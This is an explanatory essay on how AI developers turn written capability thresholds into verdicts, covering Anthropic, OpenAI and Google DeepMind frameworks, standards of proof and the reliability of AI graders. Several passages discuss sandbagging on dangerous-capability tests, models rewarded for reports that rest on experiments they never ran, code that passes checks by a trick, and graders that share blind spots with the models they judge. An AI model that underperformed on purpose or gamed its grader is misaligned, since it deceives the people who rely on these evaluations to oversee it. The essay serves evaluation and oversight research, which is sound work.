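# Capability thresholds for AI models when AI systems grade the tests

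## From a written threshold to a verdict on a model

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer describes in advance. If a model reaches it, the developer has promised stronger safeguards or a stronger case that the model is safe. Typical examples are the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon and the ability to do the work of the researchers who build AI models. The developer publishes these thresholds in a safety framework, tests its new models against them, and reaches a verdict on whether a model has met each one. The verdict can determine whether the developer sells the model, how closely it guards the model against theft and, in the most severe cases, whether it continues development.

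The description of a threshold is usually a sentence or two of prose, while most of the evidence is numerical. Getting from the description to a verdict takes several steps, and at each one somebody has to make a choice that the description leaves open.

### If-then commitments

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs, states the promise as a conditional: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. In its worked example, capability X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)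 where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model.

People who disagree about whether such dangers are near can still agree on what to do if they arrive, and a developer whose models are harmless has to do little. But under the frameworks below, the developer itself determines whether its models pose those dangers.

Capability thresholds are now common in company policies and have begun to appear in law. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories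 to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### Three frameworks and a threshold from each

Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for automated research can be met either by a model able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or by a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic defines the latter as a doubling of the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic (2026) sharpened this definition in April.

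Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. If developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. The doubled rate must also exceed both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, as opposed to more staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

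Anthropic has two lists of measures for when a model crosses the threshold. The first is its own plan, which includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development activity that AI models search for trouble, and published risk reports with outside review. The second, longer list is for the whole industry, and recommends that each developer make a strong argument that users, thieves, its own insiders and the model itself will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the second list on its own, but it promises to delay development if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. What Anthropic will do after a model crosses the threshold therefore depends partly on what other companies do.

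OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in self-improvement if its effect equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' position in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Generally, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified what would satisfy the Critical standard, and the framework called for halting further development until it had.

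In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In version 3.0, as excerpted by METR, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added lower "tracked capability levels", which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in an update to an older post. According to a newsletter summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger proportionate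 assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. They are early-warning thresholds, which a developer sets low enough that a model reaches them before the capability threshold itself.

None of the three passages specifies a test or the score that would count as reaching the threshold.

### A test with 1,000 tasks

The test and the developer in this example are invented. In its framework, the developer promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, which is written as "can do the day-to-day work of a research engineer without supervision".

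The text cannot be measured as it stands, so the developer needs an indicator, meaning a test, survey or trend that it will treat as evidence. It collects 1,000 research tasks of the sort its engineers do: find out why a training run keeps failing, reproduce a published result, make a slow program faster. Each would take a skilled engineer somewhere between a few hours and a few days. (An indicator need not be a set of tasks. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic rested one verdict of early 2026 mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because its models had outgrown most of the task tests.)

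Next the developer has to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. A model on its own only produces text. To do research it needs a harness, the software that lets it open files, run programs and take many turns at a problem. The developer chooses the harness, the instructions, the computing budget and any extra training for the test, and all of these affect the score. The system under test is the model together with its tools. OpenAI commits to using the strongest settings, a variant of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available harness. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The invented developer allows one attempt at each task.

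Next, a person or a program grades each of the 1,000 attempts as pass or fail. The score is the share of passes.

The cut-off is the score that counts as reaching the threshold, here 85%, or 850 passes. The threshold text does not give this figure. The developer chose it because its engineers complete about 85% of the tasks in the time allowed. That is a sensible reason, but someone else could have argued for 70% or 95% from the same text.

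Suppose the graders pass 830 attempts. The score is 83%, twenty tasks short of the threshold. If the 1,000 tasks are a random sample of research work, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points (the square root of 0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000). The same model could plausibly have reached the threshold on another 1,000 tasks of the same kind.

Somebody has to interpret a test score before it becomes a verdict on the model. At OpenAI, the results of automated tests go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. OpenAI describes its cut-offs as "indicative", meaning that a model that reaches one may have crossed the capability threshold. The committee can find that the model has crossed it, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or outside experts. Its recommendations on safeguards then go to OpenAI's leadership,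 which can approve or reject them. When the scores stay under their cut-offs, the committee may close the matter without further evidence, so a mistake that lowers a score could also prevent the deep dive that would have caught it.

Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Staff choose the evidence as models arrive and explain their reasoning in a risk report. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. This avoids tying a serious decision to a test that may be obsolete by the time the decision is made, but it also leaves outsiders with no cut-off to hold the company to.

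In the last step, the score determines which safeguards the model needs. At 83%, the hypothetical developer releases its model with the usual protections. At 85%, or 20 more passes out of 1,000, it would first have to tighten security around the weights, restrict what the model may do inside the company, and write a detailed argument that the model is safe.

### A real verdict

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI publicly went through nearly all the steps from threshold to verdict with a model named Astra. The threshold was Critical in cybersecurity, which covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule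 out that Astra had reached this threshold.

OpenAI acted before it had a firmer finding. It paused some of its work, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August many research jobs on Astra and on cybersecurity were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first that OpenAI had placed at that level.

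OpenAI acted on a finding of "cannot rule out", which is weaker than "meets". Its framework allows this because work on safeguards is supposed to begin once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. The company has since added more points at which it must reach a verdict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

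### Who marks the attempts

Ten years ago a researcher could check a model's answers at a glance, but the invented test takes much longer to mark. An attempt at a two-day engineering task produces hundreds of lines of code, logs of failed experiments and a written account of what worked. If an expert needs an hour to mark one attempt, a run of 1,000 attempts takes 1,000 hours. A developer that wants to test five successive versions of a model under four different harnesses needs 20 such runs, or 20,000 hours of marking, which is about ten years of one person's working time. Few people are qualified to do it, and most of them have other work, often building the next model.

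Faster release schedules also encourage developers to automate evaluations. OpenAI says its releases are becoming more frequent, so it relies on "scalable" (automated) evaluations and does periodic deep dives to check that they still work.

An automated grader is a program or AI model that decides whether an attempt at a task succeeds. Some graders run code. If the task was to repair a program, the grader runs the repaired version against a set of checks and passes it if the outputs are right. If the task was to speed up a program, the grader times it. These graders cost little to run and give the same answer every time, or nearly every time, but they test only what their checks cover, so a program that produces the expected outputs by a trick also passes.

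Other graders compare the model's final answer with a stored one. They check for the right letter in a multiple-choice question, or for a number within a certain margin. This suits tasks with a single short answer that somebody already knows. These graders don't check how the model reached its answer, and they may fail a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Much research work, such as designing an experiment or drawing a conclusion from data, has neither a decisive check nor a single right answer. To grade it, developers have an expert write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain, and a language model compares each attempt with the rubric and gives it a mark. The expert writes the rubric once, and the model applies it thousands of times. But the model has to interpret the rubric, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Developers also combine methods, for instance by running code to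 see whether it works and having a model read it for signs of cheating.

### One grader for training and testing

Developers used graders to train models before using graders to judge dangerous capabilities. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training program uses these scores as rewards, adjusting the model's weights slightly so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more likely and the others less likely. Over many tasks, the model gets better at whatever earns a high score.

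Training a model on graded tasks needs the same equipment as the invented test: a stock of tasks, a harness, and a grader fast enough to mark huge numbers of attempts. A developer that has built these for training has a strong practical reason to reuse them for testing. Suppose its grader passes research reports that look thorough but rely on an experiment the model never ran. Those reports earn reward during training, so the model writes more of them. If the same grader then marks the 1,000 tasks, it passes such reports again, and the score rises towards 85% even though the model is no better at research engineering.

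## What it means for a threshold to keep its meaning

A capability threshold keeps its meaning if two equally capable models, judged at different times, get the same verdict. Suppose the invented developer with the 1,000 tasks decides in January that a model has reached its threshold, then decides in September that a second model, equally good at research engineering, has not. The difference must come from the developer, which may have reworded the threshold, changed the grader or the harness, or started to demand stronger proof. Any of these changes could be reasonable, but a reader who compares the two verdicts will wrongly conclude that the second model is weaker.

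Chance affects every test score, so two equal models can get different verdicts even on the same day. A more exact version of the definition allows for this. Write *c* for a model's capability, *t* for the date and *V* for the verdict. The threshold keeps its meaning if

P(*V* = reached | *c*, *t*) = P(*V* = reached | *c*)

for every capability and every date. To someone who already knew how capable the model was, the date would give no further clue to the verdict. Designers of psychological tests call the same property measurement invariance. They want it when, for example, they compare the scores of people of different ages.

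Nobody can observe capability directly, so nobody can be sure that two different models are equal. But a model is certainly equal to itself. If the developer stores its January model and puts it through the September procedure, any change in the verdict beyond chance comes from the procedure. (Better tools complicate this, because they can let the same model do more than it could before.)

### Validity and reliability

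An indicator is valid if it tracks the danger the threshold describes, and reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. Neither property is necessary for a threshold to keep its meaning, and the two together are not sufficient.

A model that repeats a multiple-choice virology exam gets nearly the same score each time, so the exam is reliable. It may not be valid, because answering questions about a virus is very different from growing one. If the developer never changes the exam or the cut-off, the threshold will keep its meaning for ten years, even if the exam measures the wrong thing. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help measures the danger much more directly, but if it has only a few dozen participants, repeating it could easily give a different result.

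Suppose the developer has a valid and reliable test but raises the cut-off from 85% to 90% between January and September. A model that scores 87% would reach the threshold in January but not in September, even though nothing is wrong with the test itself.

### Hard cases

A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. A threshold keeps its meaning after saturation as long as the developer accepts the result. If the threshold is 85%, every model that scores above 85% has reached it, however high the score. But the developer may well decide that the test was too easy, and it may be right. Anthropic found that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it did not think the passes were strong evidence that the risk was high. It supported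 a laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such a study ends.

Those quick tests could only show that a model which failed them was probably safe, so they show nothing once every model passes. The threshold loses its meaning if the developer then switches to a harder test and presents the new results as a continuation of the old ones. A model that scored 88% on the old test might score 40% on the new one, and its result would go from "reached" to "not reached" even though the model hadn't changed.

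If a developer makes a vague phrase precise after seeing the results, it is harder to tell whether the threshold has changed. Suppose a threshold refers to "dramatic acceleration", and the developer estimates that its models have made research 1.7 times as fast. It then defines "dramatic" as a doubling. Strictly, this doesn't move the threshold, because 1.7 was neither clearly dramatic nor clearly undramatic. But the developer may have chosen the definition to fit the estimate. Without a draft dated before the measurement, an outsider can't know whether the developer would still have chosen a doubling if the estimate had been 2.3. The outsider can, however, check whether the threshold was crossed under each reasonable reading of the original phrase. The new definition is harmless if every reading gives the same result, but otherwise the developer has decided the result while appearing only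 to clarify the phrase.

Sometimes a threshold changes because the developer was wrong about the threat. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records in its changelog that the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" a year later. Reaching the checkpoint led to further tests and preparation but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards it later introduced against chemical and biological weapons. Keeping the old threshold would have preserved its meaning, but it would have required safeguards that Anthropic no longer thought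 were needed. A developer in this position should change the threshold, but the verdicts before and after the change can no longer be compared as one series.

In May 2026, Anthropic made its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need to recruit. But the catastrophe now only has to be comparable with COVID-19 or worse.

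Anthropic said the revised threshold tracked the threat more closely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic concedes in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, but concludes that the models do not meet the new threshold. The models may well have met the old one, depending on how destructive the weapons in question would be, and Anthropic could have settled this by assessing them under both wordings.

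These cases suggest that a change of wording clarifies a threshold if it picks out one of the readings the old text allowed, and that it moves the threshold if some possible model would clearly fall on one side under the old text and on the other under the new.

### Anthropic's research threshold, version by version

Anthropic has had a threshold for automated AI research since October 2024 and has reworded it four times.

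| Version | In force from | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The ability to significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels. AI R&D-4: the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". AI R&D-5: the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | One level: the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
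| 3.1 | April 2026 | Full substitution for Anthropic's research staff, or twice the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities that Anthropic would expect without significant AI help |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended rate observed without such help |

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels and presented this as a minor update to clarify which thresholds needed safeguards beyond ASL-3. By its account, the policy already covered both abilities. If so, a model that could replace a junior researcher would have reached an AI research threshold both before and after the split. The change let Anthropic attach different safeguards to the two levels.

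Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, raised the threshold. A model that can do all of a junior researcher's work but leaves the pace of AI progress well short of double reached a threshold under the old policy and reaches none under the new one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic had already used the same formula, two years of progress in one, to explain what AI R&D-5 meant. The company had therefore kept the higher level and dropped the lower one. It also dropped the lower level's commitment to produce an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had identified and dealt with the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own.

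Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold at an unfortunate time. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, while admitting that a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. In the company's defence, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of that judgment. The new policy also has a separate category for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, so part of AI R&D-4's purpose survived. But Anthropic concedes in the same policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, and AI R&D-4 was a threshold of that kind.

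In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its two-years-in-one formula meant twice the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities. Some readers had taken it to mean that researchers become twice as productive, which is a much lower threshold. In Anthropic's illustration of an ordinary year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. If AI tools doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grew as usual, the gain would be 3 × 9 = 27 times. That is three triplings instead of the usual two, or one and a half times the normal rate. Doubling the overall rate takes four triplings, so algorithms would have to advance at three times their normal pace if computing power grew as usual. Researchers who are twice as productive may not even double the pace of algorithmic progress, since they still have to wait for experiments to run.

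The February phrase referred to progress, so reading it as a claim about productivity was always a stretch, and the April wording clarifies this. But the April wording also changed the baseline. The February phrase compares progress with a fixed period, 2018 to 2024, while the April wording compares it with the rate Anthropic would now expect without significant AI help, which somebody has to estimate. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year on some index in the earlier period, and Anthropic thinks that today, with far more money in the field, it would run at 14 even without AI. A measured rate of 22 would be more than double the February baseline but well short of double the April one, so it would meet only the February threshold. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that the change did not significantly alter the substance of the policy, but the policy's own changelog mentions "some substantive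 changes", which seems closer to the truth.

By July 2026, Anthropic had decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. Suppose progress without AI help has never run faster than 10 points a year for long, and a shortage of chips would now cut it to 5, but AI tools bring it back up to 11. Under the April wording, this meets the main condition because 11 is more than double the expected 5. Under the July wording, progress must also be double the historical 10, so 11 falls short of the required 20.

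Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", where AI progress feeds on itself. If the slowdown keeps cancelling out the help from AI, there is a good argument that the trend will continue. But the chip shortage might end, and the same models could then push progress past the threshold within months. Equally capable models can therefore get different verdicts depending on the supply of chips, so this part of the threshold measures the state of the industry more than the capability of a model.

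The July version also sets a higher standard of proof. Anthropic used to require that a continuation of the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, and it now requires that this "seems likely". The research threshold also helps determine when Anthropic needs outside review. The policy requires a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version omits important information. Otherwise a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic regularly briefs on its risk reports, asks for one. Raising the threshold therefore delays the point at which an outsider must check Anthropic's reasoning even if the Trust hasn't asked for a review.

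Anthropic's verdict appears in its August 2026 risk report, which covers its models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new research definition harder to parse "but fine". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do research. The Next Web reported that Anthropic believes AI has made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If that estimate is right, the models probably fall short under the April wording as well, and the July change did not decide the verdict. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold is about whether the estimate is right.

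### The argument over the February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy changed much more than the research threshold. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide those safeguards. Williams and Freund found that the new version drops this language and turns the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

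Anthropic published its reasons with the new version. The thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached some of them, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. It had taken precautions in these cases, but its uncertainty weakened its argument that other companies and governments should act. Governments had moved slowly in any case. The safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND considers protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and expects such protection to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

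Williams and Freund also report the argument that if reaching a threshold triggers a pause or very expensive safeguards, the company has an incentive not to declare that it has reached it. Staff who choose and interpret the evidence will be under pressure to find that the newest model falls just short, and the pressure will grow as models approach the threshold. A verdict is more likely to be honest if the company has promised to do less in response, but it also matters less for the same reason.

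Williams and Freund's first reaction to Anthropic's rewritten policy was "rather negative", but it improved as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They think it is better to admit such limits than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. They also welcome the regular risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They worry that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

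Some people took the pause commitment to be binding, and Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic did not correct them. Critics like thezvi have stopped taking documents that make such commitments literally. Thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but looks harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it, and that the developer will treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically falls short. Thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to make a strict one. But they should need a much stronger reason than they do now, especially when a model is about to reach the threshold, and they should sometimes accept the consequences of a rule they have come to think is mistaken.

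A company and outsiders want different things from a threshold. A rough line is good enough for managing the company, because the people who reword it know what they meant, but outsiders have only the text. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous results is a good reason not to make a pause depend on one sharp line. It is a much weaker reason for dropping AI R&D-4, because the commitment there was to write a case about the risks of misaligned models, and Anthropic was already writing similar reports.

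### Standards of proof

The verdict on a model depends on what the developer has to prove, even if the threshold's wording never changes. Under a ruling-out standard, the developer treats the model as having reached the threshold unless there is good evidence that it has not. Under a ruling-in standard, the developer treats the model as below the threshold until there is good evidence otherwise. A developer can also leave the question open and act as if the model had reached the threshold.

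In the invented test, the model passed 830 of 1,000 tasks, and the cut-off is 850. Allowing for chance in the selection of tasks, the 95% interval around its score runs from about 80.7% to 85.3%. Because the interval includes the cut-off, the developer can neither rule out nor establish that the model has reached the threshold. Under the first standard, the model therefore needs stronger safeguards, while under the second the developer can release it with the usual protections. At the same confidence level, the developer can rule the threshold out at 826 passes or fewer and establish that the model has reached it at 871 or more. For scores from 827 to 870, the verdict depends on the standard of proof. This range allows only for chance, and doubts about the grader, the elicitation or the validity of the test make it wider.

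Anthropic's older policies leaned towards requiring evidence that a model had not reached a threshold. Version 2.0 required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, and a 2025 edition let Anthropic deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from them. Under the current policy, Anthropic considers the research threshold met "if we determine that" one of its two conditions holds. Read literally, this wording requires a finding that the model has reached the threshold. If Anthropic is unsure, the model would have needed stronger safeguards under the old rule but has not reached the threshold under the new one. For such models, this change may matter more than any of the changes to the definition of progress.

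The February 2026 verdict on Opus 4.6 came just before that shift. Anthropic wrote that ruling out AI R&D-4 now took assessments "more subjective than we would like", but it still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anyone who accepted only objective tests as grounds for ruling out would have had to treat the threshold as reached. Under a ruling-in standard, it would have been easy to conclude that the model had not crossed. By publishing a sabotage report, Anthropic acted to a limited extent as if the model had crossed, because the report covered much of what the affirmative case required after a crossing would have covered.

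Saturated tests make the choice of standard more important. When every new model passes, the tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, and they may be too easy to show that it is above. A developer with a ruling-out standard must then treat every new model as above the threshold, including some that are not. Under a ruling-in standard, new models can keep counting as below the threshold, however capable they become, until somebody builds a better test. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest evaluations are already saturated and no longer register gains in capability.

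The two standards would have treated OpenAI's Astra model differently. On 7 August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it found that Astra had reached it. The level itself did not change between those dates. Under a strict ruling-out standard, Astra would have been classed as Critical 25 days earlier, and OpenAI's framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards for that level. Under a strict ruling-in standard, OpenAI could have continued development until 1 September under the rules for High, which generally require safeguards only before release.

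"Acting as if crossed" can mean doing a lot or very little. In 2025, when Anthropic could not settle whether its models had passed a biological threshold, it introduced the whole ASL-3 standard. For Opus 4.6, it wrote a report. OpenAI's partial pause in August fell in between. A developer that intends to act on "cannot rule out" would need to specify beforehand which safeguards that finding triggers. Otherwise, two models with the same evidence against them could be treated very differently.

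## Graders that depend on the system they grade

Grading a research task can take much longer than the hour assumed for the invented test. In OpenAI's 2025 benchmark *PaperBench*, AI agents try to replicate published machine-learning papers. A human expert may need tens of hours to grade one attempt, so OpenAI had language models grade the attempts as well. The best of these graders ran on o3-mini-high, one of OpenAI's own models.

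A grader is dependent if it shares its origin, training data or training process with the system it grades, or if that system helped to build it. The same grader can therefore be dependent for one model and independent for another. For example, a grader from OpenAI comes from a different company than an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it may share training data, methods and weaknesses with an agent built on an OpenAI model.

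### Degrees of dependence

The table runs roughly from weak dependence to strong. A grader can depend on the model it grades in several ways at once. For example, a simple program written by the developer's staff has only a weak tie to the model, unless the developer also used that program to reward the model during training.

| What the grader shares with the tested model | How this could happen in the invented test | Use in threshold evaluations |
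|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer's staff write a program that checks the answers | Documented |
| Model family | An older model from the same series marks the attempts | Documented |
| The model itself | Another copy of the tested model marks the attempts | Possible, but not confirmed |
| Training examples | The developer trains the grader on the tested model's attempts, or on pass and fail marks the model gave | Hypothetical |
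| Construction | The tested model writes the rubric, prepares the grader's data or runs its training | Hypothetical for thresholds, documented for other evaluations |
| Training reward | The grader also supplied the rewards that trained the tested model | Hypothetical |

Anthropic used an older model from the same family, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help check its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the company's account, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Sonnet read a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts and looked for refusals, deliberate mistakes and other signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). A researcher then reviewed the transcripts Sonnet had flagged, which could correct its false alarms but could not catch any sandbagging it had missed.

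Claude also supplied evidence for a verdict on the AI research threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic argued that the model could not fully substitute for the company's research staff, and called examples of the model's mistakes "a significant reason" for this finding. Claude had searched transcripts of 886 everyday uses of the model inside the company for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, and for clear problems that seemed fixable. Anthropic then grouped the mistakes and chose which examples to publish. It identifies the grader only as "Claude", so the grader may have been an older model or Mythos 5 itself.

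The same system card shows the tested model helping to build evaluations, though not evaluations of a capability threshold. Claude had built an evaluation of fiction writing over several sessions, and in a later one it ran the evaluation on four versions of Anthropic's models. In another session, an engineer asked it to run a script that translated a bank of safety test prompts into six languages.

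No developer is known to have based a threshold verdict on a grader from any of the three hypothetical categories. But this is only weak evidence that none has, because developers seldom publish how they trained their graders.

### How a grader's errors change the score

A grader can fail a successful attempt or pass a failed one. Write *p* for the share of attempts that truly succeed, *s* for the share of successes that the grader passes, and *f* for the false-pass rate, which is the share of failures that it passes. Then

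observed pass rate = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Suppose a model truly succeeds at 800 of the 1,000 tasks in the invented test, so *p* = 0.80. If *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10, the grader passes 760 of the 800 successes and 20 of the 200 failures. The score is 78%, below the 85% cut-off.

The developer then switches to a more lenient grader, with *s* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.40. This grader passes 784 successes and 80 failures, for a score of 86.4%. The model now reaches the threshold, although it is no better at research engineering.

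A harsh grader can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a stronger model succeeds at 900 tasks, and the grader has *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05. The grader passes 810 of the successes and 5 of the failures, for a score of 81.5%. The model's true success rate is above the cut-off, but the developer concludes that it has not reached the threshold.

Changing the grader therefore has much the same effect as changing the cut-off. To reach the developer's written cut-off of 85%, a model needs a true success rate of 88.2% with the original grader, 77.6% with the lenient one and 94.1% with the harsh one.

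In a test of this kind, a lenient grader trips the threshold early and a harsh one trips it late. How much each error matters depends on how many attempts succeed. Near 85%, there are almost six successes for every failure, so the score depends much more on *s* than on *f*. Harsh grading therefore matters most when a model is close to a high cut-off. On a new and difficult test where the model succeeds at only 10% of tasks, *f* matters more. A false-pass rate of 0.40 would then add 36 points to the score, which can make a weak model look moderately capable.

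A grader can be too harsh because it fails to recognise correct but unexpected work. Aigazine reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on an AI research benchmark under automatic grading, and that human reviewers raised its score to 95%. In some cases the model had used a correct technique that the benchmark's designers had not expected. If the reviewers were right and the automatic grader passed no incorrect work, it passed about 82% of the correct work (78 divided by 95). A model close to an AI research threshold would probably produce more correct but unexpected work than a weaker model.

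A single accuracy figure may not show whether a grader passes too many attempts or too few. The best grader in *PaperBench* had an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts. F1 combines the share of the grader's passes that are correct with the share of successes it passes, and a perfect grader scores 1. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A grader that passes 83% of the successes and 17% of the failures has an F1 of 0.83 and gives the correct overall pass rate of 50%. A grader that passes all of the successes and 41% of the failures has the same F1 but gives a pass rate of about 70%.

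The direction of the error also depends on what the grader is looking for. When Sonnet 4.5 checked for sandbagging, any case it missed would have led Anthropic to accept a low score as the model's best, so a threshold would trip late. When Claude searched the 886 uses of Mythos 5, any mistake it missed would have made the model look more capable than it was, so a threshold would trip early. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short, and missed mistakes would have counted against that verdict. False alarms would have supported it, but the published examples include transcript excerpts, which make false alarms easier to spot.

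### Where the errors come from

A model and its grader can miss the same errors. Suppose the tested model develops a faster training method and measures the method's accuracy on data it also used for tuning, which makes the result look better than it should. The model made this mistake because it had not learned to avoid it, and a grader trained on much the same material is likely to accept the result for the same reason. *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (2024), a study of AI feedback for programming students, cites earlier work reporting that a model's ability to grade an answer depends strongly on its ability to solve the problem.

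A grader is more likely to wrongly pass work from a related model, because the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a grader passes 5% of failures on tasks it could have done correctly, and 70% of failures where it would have made the same mistake. If 20% of an unrelated model's failures are mistakes the grader would also make, the grader's false-pass rate for that model is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18%. For a closely related model, shared mistakes might account for 70% of failures, which gives 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 70% = 50.5%. A developer that checked its grader only on the unrelated model's work would expect a false-pass rate of 18% for the related model, when the actual rate is about 50%.

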